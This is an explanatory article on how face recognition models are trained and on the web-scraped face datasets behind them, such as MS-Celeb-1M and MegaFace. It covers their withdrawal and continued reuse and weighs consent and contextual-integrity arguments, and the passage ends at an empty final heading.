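# Unauthorised use of face images to train recognition models, and attempts to prevent it by altering the images

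## How face recognition systems are trained and where a photograph enters

Face recognition is the automated identification of people from images of their faces. A modern system has two main parts, a neural network trained on millions of photographs and a database of known faces to compare with an unknown one. Companies and researchers scraped (copied in bulk) many of the photographs used for both parts from social media and other public web pages, usually without asking the people in them. In response, computer scientists have written software that slightly changes the pixels of a photograph before its owner posts it, so that a system built from the copy fails to recognise that person. Whether the change helps depends on how whoever copied the photograph uses it.

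Face recognition is widely used. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police and other government agencies, advertises a collection of more than 70 billion public images, according to Biometric Update's trade-press profile, *Clearview AI*. Metropolitan Police cameras in London scanned more than three million faces during the period covered by a police report, according to BBC News in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). A police trial in Western Australia made 900,000 scans in three months, as McConvey (2026) reported in *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*.

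All of these are cases of identification, in which the software has to work out who someone is from among many possible people. Unlocking a phone with one's face is a narrower task called verification, in which the phone compares the face in front of it with the one its owner enrolled. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, treat verification as identification with a single person in the database. They leave it out of their analysis because the phone's owner has agreed to it, while many identification systems run without the consent of the people they identify. A handheld device can do either task. In November 2026, 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trying out handheld face recognition on London's streets, and Big Brother Watch (2026), a British campaign group, objected that officers could scan people who had not consented.

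### From a web page to a cropped face

Wenger and colleagues divide an identification system's work into five stages: collecting images, preparing them, training the network, building the database and matching an unknown face. Collectors either scrape images from the internet or photograph people directly.

A collected photograph usually shows more than a face, so a program called a detector next finds each face and draws a box around it. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) names two neural networks, MTCNN and RetinaFace, as the leading detectors. Many systems then align the face by locating five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth) and rotating and scaling the picture so that these points are in the same positions in every picture. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people in large crowds, produces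 an image of 112 by 112 pixels at this step.

In an example from *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), alignment reduces a surveillance image of about 2 million pixel values to 12,544 pixels, the network reduces those to 512 numbers, and the comparison reduces the 512 numbers to one score. The early steps matter a good deal for accuracy. *CipherFace* (2025) cites research that attributes up to 42% of a system's overall performance to detection and another 6% to alignment, though these shares surely vary with the photographs. Any protective change to a photograph has to survive the same cropping and shrinking, because the network receives only the small square.

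### Training the feature extractor

The feature extractor, the network that receives the square, turns the face image into a list of numbers called an embedding, also known in legal texts as a face template or faceprint. Embeddings work like map coordinates, in that the useful information is the distance between them. No single number stands for a feature such as the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. Developers train the network to place photographs of one person close together and photographs of different people far apart, whatever the lighting or the angle of the head.

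Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, a system they built at Google, turned that aim into a formula. They trained on triplets of photographs: an anchor *a*, a second photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of somebody else. With *f* for the feature extractor, every triplet should satisfy

$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2+\alpha<\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The formula requires the squared distance between two photographs of one person to be smaller than the squared distance to a photograph of a stranger by at least a margin α, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. Suppose the two squared distances are 0.5 and 0.6. The stranger's photograph is already farther away, but 0.5 plus the margin is 0.7, which exceeds 0.6 by 0.1. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce that 0.1 and moves on to other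 triplets.

A triplet that already satisfies the formula does not change the network, so the choice of triplets matters. Always choosing the most confusable strangers could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues found that it helped to pick strangers who were farther away than the matching photograph but still inside the margin, as in the example above. They used between 100 and 200 million face crops of about 8 million people, and training took 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of computers. Many newer extractors are trained with a different formula, ArcFace, which has the same goal but puts the margin between angles instead of distances.

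A photograph used to train the network is called a training image. It needs a label that groups it with other photographs of the same person, but this can be a number, such as "person 4,071,002", instead of a name. A single photograph of someone is of limited use because a matching pair requires two, though it can still serve as the non-matching face in other people's triplets. Each training image is one of many millions and has only a slight effect on the finished network.

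Few organisations train their own extractor. According to Wenger and colleagues, many operators of face recognition, including large companies and government agencies, buy or license one from someone else. A software contract may be the only connection between the firm that trained on a person's photographs and the police force that searches for that person.

### Building the database and matching a face

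To name the person in a photograph, an operator needs a reference database as well as a trained extractor. The operator builds the database by running photographs of known people, called reference images, through the extractor and storing each resulting embedding with a name or a web link. Some reference images come from the web and others from government files, such as passport and driving-licence photographs.

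To identify an unknown person, the software crops their photograph, called the query image, and computes its embedding. It then compares that embedding with every one in the database and retrieves the most similar, which is how *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines identification.

Real embeddings have 128 numbers, or 512, or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a database holds two people. Alice's reference image has the embedding (1.0, 0.0) and Bob's has (0.0, 1.0). A street camera photographs Alice, and the extractor places the new picture at (0.95, 0.31). The distances are

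- to Alice's reference image: √((0.95 − 1.0)² + (0.31 − 0.0)²) ≈ 0.31
- to Bob's reference image: √((0.95 − 0.0)² + (0.31 − 1.0)²) ≈ 1.17

Alice's reference image is the nearer of the two, so the system answers "Alice".

A search always finds a nearest entry, even for a person who is not in the database. If a passer-by's face landed at (−0.6, −0.8), the distances would be 1.79 to Alice and 1.90 to Bob, and a system that used only the nearest entry would identify the passer-by as Alice. Operators therefore set a threshold and reject matches whose distance exceeds it. Schroff and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of faces that a threshold of 1.1 classifies correctly. Their threshold applies to squared distances, which in our example are about 0.10 for Alice's reference image, 1.38 for Bob's and 3.2 for the passer-by's closest entry, so only the first would count as a match.

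Many systems instead measure cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so a higher score means a closer match. When all embeddings have length one, as in FaceNet and, to within rounding, in the example, both measures rank the candidates in the same order. The street photograph scores 0.95 against Alice and 0.31 against Bob. Operators choose the threshold for a match, and their choices vary widely. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for city surveillance, reports a match above 0.35, whereas *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* requires 0.72, although both use ArcFace extractors and cosine similarity. Only the first would report a match between two photographs that scored 0.5. In Drishti's small validation test, at the 0.72 threshold, 93% of the reported matches were correct, and the system missed 19% of the true matches. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over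 use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the force's threshold as 0.6 or above, typically 0.64, on a scale that may not correspond to either of these.

The threshold for declaring a match has to be strict because a single police deployment can involve hundreds of millions of comparisons. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records that on 29 December 2025 officers ran cameras in the city centre for a little over four hours with a watchlist of 8,684 people. The watchlist supplied the reference images, and the passing crowd supplied 34,400 faces as queries. Checking every face against every entry takes about 300 million comparisons. If only one comparison in a million had wrongly produced a match, officers would have received about 300 false alerts. The register lists 11 alerts, none of them false, and three arrests.

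Comparisons on this scale take little memory or time. In *City Sentinel*, an embedding of 512 numbers takes up about 2 kilobytes. At that size, the embeddings of 12 million people would take up roughly 25 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* searches up to 50,000 stored faces in under 2 milliseconds.

### One photograph in several roles

Suppose Alice posts a holiday picture on a public page under her own name, and a scraper copies both the picture and the name. The company running the scraper can add the cropped face to its training set, alongside other pictures of her, to help train the extractor. It can also run the same crop through the finished extractor and store the embedding under "Alice", with a link to the page. The photograph is then both a training image and a reference image. A scraped picture without a name is less useful for either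 purpose, but it can still serve as a query.

A photograph can also change roles later. Wenger and colleagues report that US border authorities use pictures of foreign travellers, taken at points of entry, as queries and then add them to a larger government database as reference images for future searches.

Removing someone's photographs from one role leaves the others in place. If the company deleted Alice's reference image, the system could compare the street photograph only with Bob's entry. The squared distance to that entry is 1.38, above the cut-off of 1.1, so the system would return no name, even if a thousand pictures of Alice had been used in training. More importantly for anyone hoping to stay unrecognised, **a system can identify people whose photographs were never used to train it, as long as they are in its reference database.** The extractor has learned how faces differ in general,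 and it applies that to new faces.

Developers rely on a model's ability to recognise people who were not in its training set, and they test for it. Schroff and colleagues tested FaceNet on about a million images of such people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, runs the best-known public comparison of face recognition software. In a 2019 round, developers gave NIST finished programs whose workings it could not inspect, and NIST tested them mainly on 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people from its own holdings. In the largest current test, programs search a database of 12 million identities, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that took part. The programs are already trained when NIST receives them, and they can search for these people once NIST has enrolled their photographs.

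An embedding is meaningful only in relation to the extractor that produced it. Two separately trained networks will generally place the same face at unrelated coordinates, and making their outputs comparable takes extra work. An operator who switches to a better extractor can avoid that work by recomputing every embedding from the stored photographs, so the photographs remain useful long after the first model is out of date.

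### Whom the protection tools are meant to resist

Research on protective changes to images involves two parties. The photo owner alters her own pictures before posting them, and the model trainer collects photographs and builds a recognition system from them. Security papers often call the photo owner the attacker because she interferes with someone else's system, so readers moving between papers can easily lose track of who is defending what.

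According to the survey by Wenger and colleagues, designers of these tools usually assume that the trainer wants an accurate system covering a great many people and has no special interest in any one of them. Someone trying to find a particular person has more efficient means than a general face search, and the survey concludes that current tools would probably fail against a targeted effort such as hiring a private investigator. The tools are not designed to stop a stalker who already knows the victim's name.

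The photo owner has no access to the trainer's system and no authority over it. She also wants visitors to her website to recognise her in her pictures, which rules out heavy blurring and pushes designers towards changes that people barely notice. It is less clear how much she knows about the system. Wenger and colleagues counted 30 tools in 2021. Seven assumed full access to the trainer's software, which the researchers call often unrealistic, and only 12 had been tested against at least one real-world system.

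Alice can alter the pictures she posts, which a scraper may then use as training or reference images. She can affect a picture that someone else's camera takes in the street only by covering her face or wearing make-up or clothing designed to confuse the software. In the example, she may be able to shift her reference point away from (1.0, 0.0) if the reference image came from a picture she had altered, but the street photograph would remain at (0.95, 0.31).

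## Face datasets collected from the web without consent

Early face recognition researchers mostly took their own photographs. They sat people in front of a camera and changed one thing at a time, such as the lighting, angle or expression. These collections were small. One from AT&T had 400 pictures of 40 people, and FERET, among the larger ones, had 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people.

Posed photographs were a poor guide to how well software would handle ordinary ones. A laboratory could try to stage more variety, but Huang, Ramesh and colleagues pointed out in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007) that it was hard to know what to stage, such as how many subjects should wear sunglasses or how many backgrounds should contain a basketball court. They used existing photographs instead, and researchers came to call the faces in such photographs "in the wild".

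Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, all from news articles on the web. A group at Berkeley had gathered the pictures earlier and written software to match the faces with names in the captions, but only 77% of the software's labels were right. To make LFW, Huang and colleagues ran a face detector over the pictures, then deleted its mistakes and named each person by hand, using the captions as a guide. Their procedure did not include asking the people in the pictures for consent.

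LFW was used mainly to test whether software could tell if two pictures showed the same person. It was too small to train a large neural network, and 4,069 of the people in it appear only once. Its makers now warn on the *Labeled Faces in the Wild* home page that the dataset has no babies, very few children and relatively few women, and that it was never meant for vetting commercial products.

### What deep learning gained from larger sets

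By 2015 the companies with the most photographs had a clear lead in face recognition. Facebook had trained a network on 4.4 million images of about 4,000 people, and Google had trained FaceNet on up to 200 million images. Neither company could publish its collection, and university researchers had nothing comparable.

In *Deep Face Recognition* (2015), Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman, at Oxford, set out to close the gap with Google. They collected 2.6 million images of 2,622 people, a set now known as VGG Face. The network they trained on it judged 98.95% of LFW's pairs correctly, compared with 93.10% for an older method without deep learning. Google's FaceNet, trained on about 77 times as many images, scored 98.87%, or 99.63% with an extra alignment step. On this test, a scraped collection of moderate size brought a university group almost level with Google.

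As LFW was becoming too easy, *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) introduced a harder test, in which one matching picture was hidden among a million pictures of other people. Systems that scored above 95% on LFW put the right picture first in only 35% to 75% of searches. Those trained on more photographs tended to do better, but on pictures of celebrities, a system that the company NTechLab had trained on 18 million images compared well with a version of FaceNet trained on more than 500 million.

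### How three of the sets were made

The three best-known training sets differ in where their photographs came from and in the method used to decide which pictures showed the same person. MegaFace appears twice in the table because the name covers two collections.

| Set | Images | People | Source | How the makers grouped the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (2007) | 13,233 | 5,749 | News sites | By hand, using captions |
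| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 2,622 | Image search | Software ranking and human checks |
| MS-Celeb-1M (2016) | About 10 million | About 100,000 | Image search | By the name in the search, unchecked |
| MegaFace test set (2015) | 1,027,060 | At least 690,572, probably | Flickr | No grouping needed |
| MegaFace training set (2017) | 4,753,320 | 672,057 groups | Flickr | Entirely by software |

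To build **VGG Face**, according to Harvey (2021), in *VGG Face*, the Oxford group took popular names from the Internet Movie Database and downloaded 200 pictures for each of 5,000 people from Google's image search. Annotators decided who had enough usable pictures. The group then dropped anyone who also appeared in LFW or in a similar set of YouTube videos, so that those sets could still be used to test models on unfamiliar faces. For the remaining people, software ranked the candidate pictures before annotators looked at them, which saved a great deal of labour. The finished set has about 1,000 pictures per person.

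The group did not distribute the pictures, because other people owned the copyright. It published their web addresses and the position of each face, and left users to download the pictures. Its licence file nevertheless placed the images under a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission that only a copyright holder can grant. Harvey found that many of the pictures belonged to stock photo agencies. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, partly funded the project.

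**MS-Celeb-1M** (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a Microsoft project, was larger. The team took a list of people from Freebase, a public database of facts, and ranked them by how often they appeared on the web. The top million became the "celebrities" in the set's name. For the first 100,000, the team downloaded roughly 100 pictures each from search engines, about 10 million in total. For the other 900,000, Microsoft published only names, as targets for other researchers to recognise.

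The team did not check the training pictures by hand. Checking about 30,000 images for a separate test took them hundreds of hours, so the full set would have needed tens of thousands of hours. They also expected a neural network to tolerate some wrong labels. One picture filed under Steve Jobs is a composite of Jobs and Ashton Kutcher, the actor who played him.

Most of the "celebrities" on the list were little known. By the team's own count, more than 90% of them appeared in fewer than 30 web documents. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) lists some of the better-known names. Microsoft distributed 107 pictures of the security expert Bruce Schneier and 86 of the journalist Glenn Greenwald. It also listed Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, as a target but distributed no pictures of her. Harvey counted 69,219 images of 798 people whose biographies describe them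 as journalists. Researchers at a laboratory that the Chinese company SenseTime runs with the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the names without pictures as search terms and added about 7 million images of another 285,000 people.

These pictures were labelled with identities. Unlike FaceNet, Guo and colleagues' network had a separate output for each of the 100,000 people, so it learned to name those particular people. Anyone with a copy of the set could also run the pictures through another feature extractor to build a reference database of 100,000 named faces.

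**MegaFace** contains pictures of ordinary people. They came from a collection of 99.2 million photographs and 800,000 videos that Yahoo released in 2014 from its photo-sharing site Flickr, all under Creative Commons licences. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues at the University of Washington created the first MegaFace test in 2015, which required recognition models to find a matching picture among a million pictures of strangers. To include as many different people as possible, they took one photograph from each of half a million Flickr accounts, then a second, and so on, and assumed that two faces in the same photograph belonged to different people.

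Two years later, Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017), in *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*, built a training set from the same source. They had 40 million faces from 130,154 accounts and no names, so they first had to work out which pictures showed the same person. Sorting all 40 million at once failed. A single account, however, usually shows a small circle of family and friends, so they sorted one account at a time:

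1. They ran every face through an extractor already trained on VGG Face and measured the distances between the embeddings.
2. They calculated the average distance between faces in that account.
3. They linked two faces if the distance between them was small compared with that average, unless both were in the same photograph.
4. They treated each set of linked faces as one person, and dropped any with fewer than three pictures.
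5. They looked for sets whose faces were unusually far apart, removed the outliers and discarded the whole set if that did not help.

Step 3 uses the account's own average because no fixed cut-off worked for every account. In some accounts, faces were 0.90 apart on average and pictures of the same person only 0.14 apart, but in others these distances were quite different. On faces whose identity the researchers knew, the last step raised the share of correctly grouped pictures from about 85% to 98%.

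About 4.75 million faces remained, in 672,057 groups. The method assumes that nobody appears in two accounts, so a child whose mother and grandfather both posted pictures would count as two people. The number of groups is nevertheless often quoted as the number of people.

Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman chose Flickr partly because it had photographs of children, who rarely appear in celebrity photographs. In the 2015 test, people under 20 had been harder to recognise, possibly because there were too few training pictures of them. In 2019 the New York Times traced some of the MegaFace images to a brother and sister whose mother had put their childhood photographs on Flickr years earlier.

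Three groups entered both MegaFace contests, first with training data of their choice and then with only the 2017 set. In searches for celebrities among a million strangers, one group's score rose from 34% to 57%, another's fell from 76% to 59%, and the third's stayed close to 76%. The third group slightly beat the best result that Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman cite from a system trained on private data. Evidently, at least some developers could use free photographs of unnamed families in place of a company's own collection.

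### Who used them

Harvey's *MegaFace Dataset* (2021) draws on records that the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill obtained under freedom of information law. They show download requests from Europol, the Danish and Turkish police, Facebook, Google, Huawei and thousands of others. The university had announced in 2016 that more than 300 research groups were working with the dataset. The requests give a fair idea of the demand, but they do not establish what anyone did with the pictures.

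Many of those requests came from companies, although the licences for 69% of the 3.3 million photographs prohibited commercial use. All the licences required users to credit the photographer, but Harvey found that neither the dataset nor the projects using it did so. Whether permission to republish a picture also covers training a model on the face in it is a separate question.

Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M for non-commercial research only. Harvey, an artist who documents such datasets on the site Exposing.ai, checked more than 100 published research papers and found users of the set at IBM, Hitachi, Canon, Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and China's National University of Defense Technology.

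### Diversity in Faces

In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs selected from the same Flickr collection. Face recognition made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, and IBM's researchers hoped that a more varied set of pictures would help developers find and correct this bias. They added measurements of each face, including distances between features, skin colour, and estimates of age and sex.

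IBM did not ask the people in the pictures for permission, and some of them later sued. Its good intentions had, if anything, made the data more intrusive, because the measurements described faces in a detail that the photographers had never supplied. Other researchers also reused existing collections of faces in order to reduce discrimination. Racial Faces in the Wild took 3,000 people for each of four racial categories from MS-Celeb-1M, and assigned the categories by uploading the pictures to a service owned by Megvii. A group in Madrid built DiveFace from MegaFace.

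### What happened after withdrawal

Microsoft took down the MS-Celeb-1M website in the spring of 2019, after an investigation by Harvey and the Financial Times. (Harvey's page gives both April and May; other researchers give April.) The company told the newspaper it did so "because the research challenge is over". It did not ask anyone to delete or stop using copies of the dataset.

By June the full MS-Celeb-1M set was back online through Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, where users downloaded it 44 times within days. That October, Imperial College London and InsightFace, an open-source face recognition project, ran a competition for which they supplied 25 gigabytes of cropped faces from the set. In November, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used the set and posted a smaller version of the set online.

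Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured how common this was. They looked at MS-Celeb-1M, LFW and DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance footage of people on Duke University's campus that its makers also withdrew in April 2019. For each dataset, they gathered the papers that cited it or a dataset derived from it, and read a sample to see which had used the pictures. The sample for MS-Celeb-1M was 276 of 1,404 papers.

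In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or something derived from it 54 times. The sample was a fifth of the whole, so the true figure for the year is probably around 270. DukeMTMC came to 73 uses, or about 365. Some of the 2020 papers must have reported work begun before the withdrawal, which makes the numbers a little less damning than they look. On the other hand, the search missed derived sets that the researchers had not heard of, and it could not see inside companies at all. (An appendix to the study gives MS-Celeb-1M only 10,000 people. The original paper has 100,000.)

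Most of this use was through derived datasets, which have their own names and download pages. They accounted for 72 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC. Peng and colleagues found five datasets that still offered pictures from MS-Celeb-1M, including versions with the wrong labels removed. LFW, which has not been withdrawn, has at least 20 derived datasets, as Narayanan noted in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*.

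Trained models are even harder to recall, because they keep working without the photographs. Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 20 of which were still available when they checked. Only three of the 21 kept the restriction to non-commercial use. The other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use, so a company could download a model without ever handling the photographs or knowing whose faces the model was trained on.

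*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, and compared this with the earlier count of 21. The two counts measure different things. The later researchers searched Google for the dataset's name together with the word "GitHub", whereas Peng and colleagues had looked for trained models of six common types. A search for the original name could easily miss projects that use a renamed copy or only the finished model.

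A University of Oxford group withdrew VGGFace2, a successor to VGG Face with more than 3 million images of over 9,000 people, but Academic Torrents lists it under the title *Vggface2*. Oxford University Innovation, the university's commercial arm, offers the model trained on the original VGG Face dataset among its available technologies, on a page titled *VGG-Face*.

### Sets still in use

Researchers who published new face recognition methods in 2025 were still training on MS-Celeb-1M, mostly in a cleaned version called MS1MV2. They also used CASIA-WebFace, a 2014 set of about half a million celebrity pictures, and parts of WebFace260M, which a Chinese team released in 2021. WebFace260M has 260 million images, far more than any dataset Microsoft published. The team searched the web for 4 million names, a million of which came from Microsoft's old list of celebrities.

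It is much harder to say what a particular product was trained on. City Sentinel and Drishti use ArcFace, for instance, but this doesn't identify their training data, because developers have applied that formula to many datasets. InsightFace offers ready-made ArcFace models for download, some trained on cleaned MS-Celeb-1M pictures and others on newer scraped datasets. A developer who uses one of these models also relies on the photographs it was trained on.

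### Clearview AI's collection

Clearview AI also copies photographs from the web, but it keeps them as reference images, each with a link to the page it came from. The company had more than 3 billion images in January 2020, when the New York Times brought it to wide attention. It now advertises more than 70 billion, about 7,000 times as many as MS-Celeb-1M. Regulators in several European countries have fined the company for collecting the images.

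A Flickr picture in MegaFace had no name attached, but if the same picture is in Clearview's database, a police officer can use it to find the account that posted it.

Clearview openly describes its product, the search database, but less is known about the photographs that trained its extractor. The company's own collection would be an obvious source. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, also asked to download MegaFace, a public training set, but his request does not show that Clearview trained its software on it.

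## Whether a public photograph may be used, and whom training harms

A common defence of the face datasets is that the photographs were already public. "Public" can mean that anyone could open the page, that a copyright licence allowed copying, that the photographer agreed to the use, or that the person in the picture did. One of these can easily be true without the others. Many of the pictures in VGG Face, for example, were visible to anyone with a search engine but belonged to stock photo agencies, which charge for their use.

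### What a licence covers

The Flickr pictures are a harder case because their owners had chosen Creative Commons licences, which give advance permission to copy. Harvey (2022) reports in *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem* that the researchers who released the large Flickr collection in 2014 called it "free and legal to use", but objects that the licences came with conditions. Of the roughly 470 million Creative Commons items on Flickr in February 2022, nearly two-thirds excluded commercial use, and about 97% required crediting the photographer.

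Even a collector who met every condition of the licence would have permission only from the copyright owner, usually the photographer, and not from the person in the picture. Ryan Merkley, who ran the organisation behind the licences, said in 2019 that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" (quoted in Dulhanty and Wong, 2020, *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*). Obeying the licence can even make things worse for a family, because it requires crediting the photographer, which puts a real name, often a relative's, next to the faces.

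Brett Gaylor, a Canadian filmmaker, found his honeymoon photographs in both MegaFace and IBM's Diversity in Faces. A couple who post such photographs under an open licence agree that strangers may look at them and perhaps reprint them. Because the photographer and the people shown may be the same, this is about as close as the Flickr collections come to real permission. It is still not full permission, because nobody asked about face recognition, and people choosing a licence in Flickr's early years had little reason to think of it.

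Journalists usually pose willingly for their byline pictures, but a newspaper or agency may own the images. Microsoft's team listed many journalists as "celebrities" because their names appeared on the web. People with a public role have to accept more attention to their work than others do, but recognising a reporter on a street camera has little to do with that work and could expose whoever the reporter is meeting.

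A bystander in a holiday photograph has not agreed to anything and may not know the photograph exists, but a face detector will still detect their face. The photographer cannot agree on a stranger's behalf, so a collector cannot tell from the licence what the bystander would accept.

Parents can agree to things for a young child, and the mother of the brother and sister in MegaFace had chosen to put their pictures on Flickr. But a parent's permission is normally provisional. Once grown, a child can leave a school or religion that a parent chose, and ought to be able to reconsider a photograph too. By then other people may have copied the dataset and trained models on it, as happened with MS-Celeb-1M, and there is no practical way to withdraw the picture.

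### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), is the most influential account of why a photograph's being public is not enough to justify using it. She holds that every social setting has rules, many of them unwritten, about who may pass on what information to whom. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary. Privacy in this sense does not require secrecy, because information can be shared widely without any loss of privacy if the sharing follows the rules of the setting.

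In a later restatement, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five features that describe any movement of personal information. The fifth, which she calls the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "with the subject's consent". Applied to a family picture that ended up in MegaFace, they look like this:

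| Feature | Posting the picture | Building the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The family | The same family |
| Sender | A parent with a Flickr account | A university team |
| Recipient | Friends and other Flickr visitors | Face recognition developers |
| Type of information | A picture of a family occasion | Cropped faces, grouped by person |
| Transmission principle | People look, and may reuse the picture under its licence | Developers download in bulk without telling the family |

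Everything except the subject has changed. A defender might answer that anyone can visit an open web page, so the developers were always part of its possible audience. Nissenbaum rejects this kind of argument even for things that happen in plain view. Ten people each glancing into your shopping cart on different days is not the same as one company recording its contents every time. A video camera in the street also prevents passers-by from seeing who is looking at them, as they normally can.

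Nissenbaum treats such a change as a violation only provisionally, then weighs the interests of the people affected, broader values such as political freedom, and the purposes of the setting itself. In medicine, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. The weighing can also go against the individual, and she accepts that doctors may sometimes have to give patients' information to public health officials, regardless of the patients' wishes, to stop a disease from spreading. So **contextual integrity does not always require consent**, which is only one of many possible transmission principles.

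In the case of MegaFace, the families seem to have the stronger claim. Developers got a free training set, while the families got nothing and faced a small additional risk. Photo-sharing sites also depend on people being willing to share, and users who expect strangers to build face recognition from their albums have a good reason to make them private.

Nissenbaum also argues that permission to hold one piece of information does not automatically cover whatever a company can work out from it. Her best-known example is the retailer Target, which used customers' purchases to work out who was pregnant. An embedding is a similar case, since the family shared a picture of a day at the beach, and the software derived a measurement that can identify them elsewhere. She is also increasingly inclined to add a sixth feature to the theory, the use that the recipient makes of the information. This may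 be necessary to account for training, because when a social network trains a model on pictures its users uploaded, the sender, recipient and picture can all stay the same and only the use is new.

### What people expect

A theory built on social expectations needs evidence of what people expect. Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments in which people's judgements took account of all five features. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) reported that nearly half of the British public thought people should be able to consent to face recognition or opt out. In a survey of 2,006 Australian adults in April and May 2024, 90% wanted to know when and where face recognition was being used on them, according to Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology*.

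Americans asked about medical uses of face images were more accepting. *Many US Adults Worry About Facial Image Data in Healthcare Settings* (2021) describes a survey of more than 4,000 adults, which researchers at Lurie Children's published as *A survey of US public perspectives on facial recognition technology* (2021). Across eight scenarios, 15% to 25% of respondents found the use of face images unacceptable, and roughly 30% to 50% either found it unacceptable or were unsure.

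In 2020, Nature surveyed 480 researchers in face recognition, computer vision and AI, two-thirds of them from Europe and North America. Some were deeply concerned about the ethics of the field, while others saw no problem with academic studies, according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*.

These figures are about recognising people or using their pictures in health care. They suggest that many people want to know about such uses and have a choice, but someone could object to a camera in a shop and not mind a university training a model on an old Flickr picture, or the reverse. People's expectations about training are therefore still largely a guess.

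The main objection to contextual integrity is that this kind of uncertainty would favour companies if courts adopted the theory (Diamantis, 2025, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*). When a technology is new, a judge has to choose an older setting to compare it with and then decide which values count. In a dispute over Flickr pictures, a company could compare itself to a scholar in a public archive, and the family could compare it to a stranger copying their photo album. Diamantis argues that companies will tend to win such arguments over time because they have more money and appear in court more often, but proposes no alternative and concedes that every other theory may be worse.

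A related difficulty is that Nissenbaum gives established practices the benefit of the doubt. Researchers have routinely scraped face images since about 2007, so a collector could now claim to be following an established practice. Nissenbaum acknowledges that powerful people may have shaped what counts as normal. Scraping was normal among researchers, but most of the people in the pictures had no opportunity to accept or reject it, so it would be odd to treat their silence as agreement.

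### The case for asking first

The comparison of the two columns shows that the use of the picture has changed, but the claim that collectors should have asked each person needs a further argument. It can be put in three premises:

1. A face identifies a person and cannot be replaced.
2. Agreeing to one use of a photograph does not mean agreeing to every other use.
3. Training a feature extractor serves to identify people.

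If all three are true, collectors are using a person's face, which is permanent and personal, without that person's agreement and for a purpose that could harm them, so collectors should ask first.

It is hard to dispute that faces are permanent, whereas the owner of a stolen password can choose a new one. Dulhanty and Wong add that a camera can capture a face from a distance without the person noticing, and that covering it attracts attention. Although people show their faces to everyone they pass, a passer-by rarely learns their names, which face recognition supplies. This argument is strongest for reference images, which connect a face to a name or a web page. A training picture in MegaFace had only a group number, so storing it there did not by itself tell anyone who the person was.

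Nissenbaum argues that people can limit what they agree to. The best objection is that this could imply that every unforeseen use of a photograph needs permission, yet a novelist may study faces in public photographs, and a critic may write about the pictures, without asking anybody. Face recognition differs from these uses because it can take away the photographed person's ability to go unrecognised.

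Most disagreement is about the purpose of training. Developers can reply that training also advances science and that face recognition can find missing people. These benefits count, and Dulhanty and Wong's study is a hard case for anyone who thinks collectors must always ask for consent. To investigate the effects of missing consent, they used a model trained on Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, along with about a million MegaFace pictures, all collected without consent. They argued that only a realistic test could inform the debate, which is fair. But researchers cannot easily confine the benefit to research, since MS-Celeb-1M also had commercial users.

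IBM made Diversity in Faces to reduce bias, which is a more specific benefit because a system's mistakes harm the people it recognises badly. Dulhanty and Wong point out that greater accuracy can also make oppressive uses more effective. African Americans and Hispanics are over-represented in American mugshot databases, so they would be subject to more of the improved searches. The need for more varied faces is a reason to recruit and pay more varied volunteers, but it does not justify using under-represented people's faces without their consent.

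The need to contact hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom the collector cannot name, is also a serious obstacle to asking permission. Still, Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal field's ethical backslide* recounts that the people who posed for most of the early datasets had given full consent. The makers of MegaFace knew which Flickr account each picture came from and could at least have written to the account holders, although the account holders could not have consented for everyone in their pictures. A rule of asking first would have made datasets smaller and less varied, and probably slowed progress. Whether that would have been acceptable depends partly on how much harm the training did.

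### Whether training on people makes them easier to recognise

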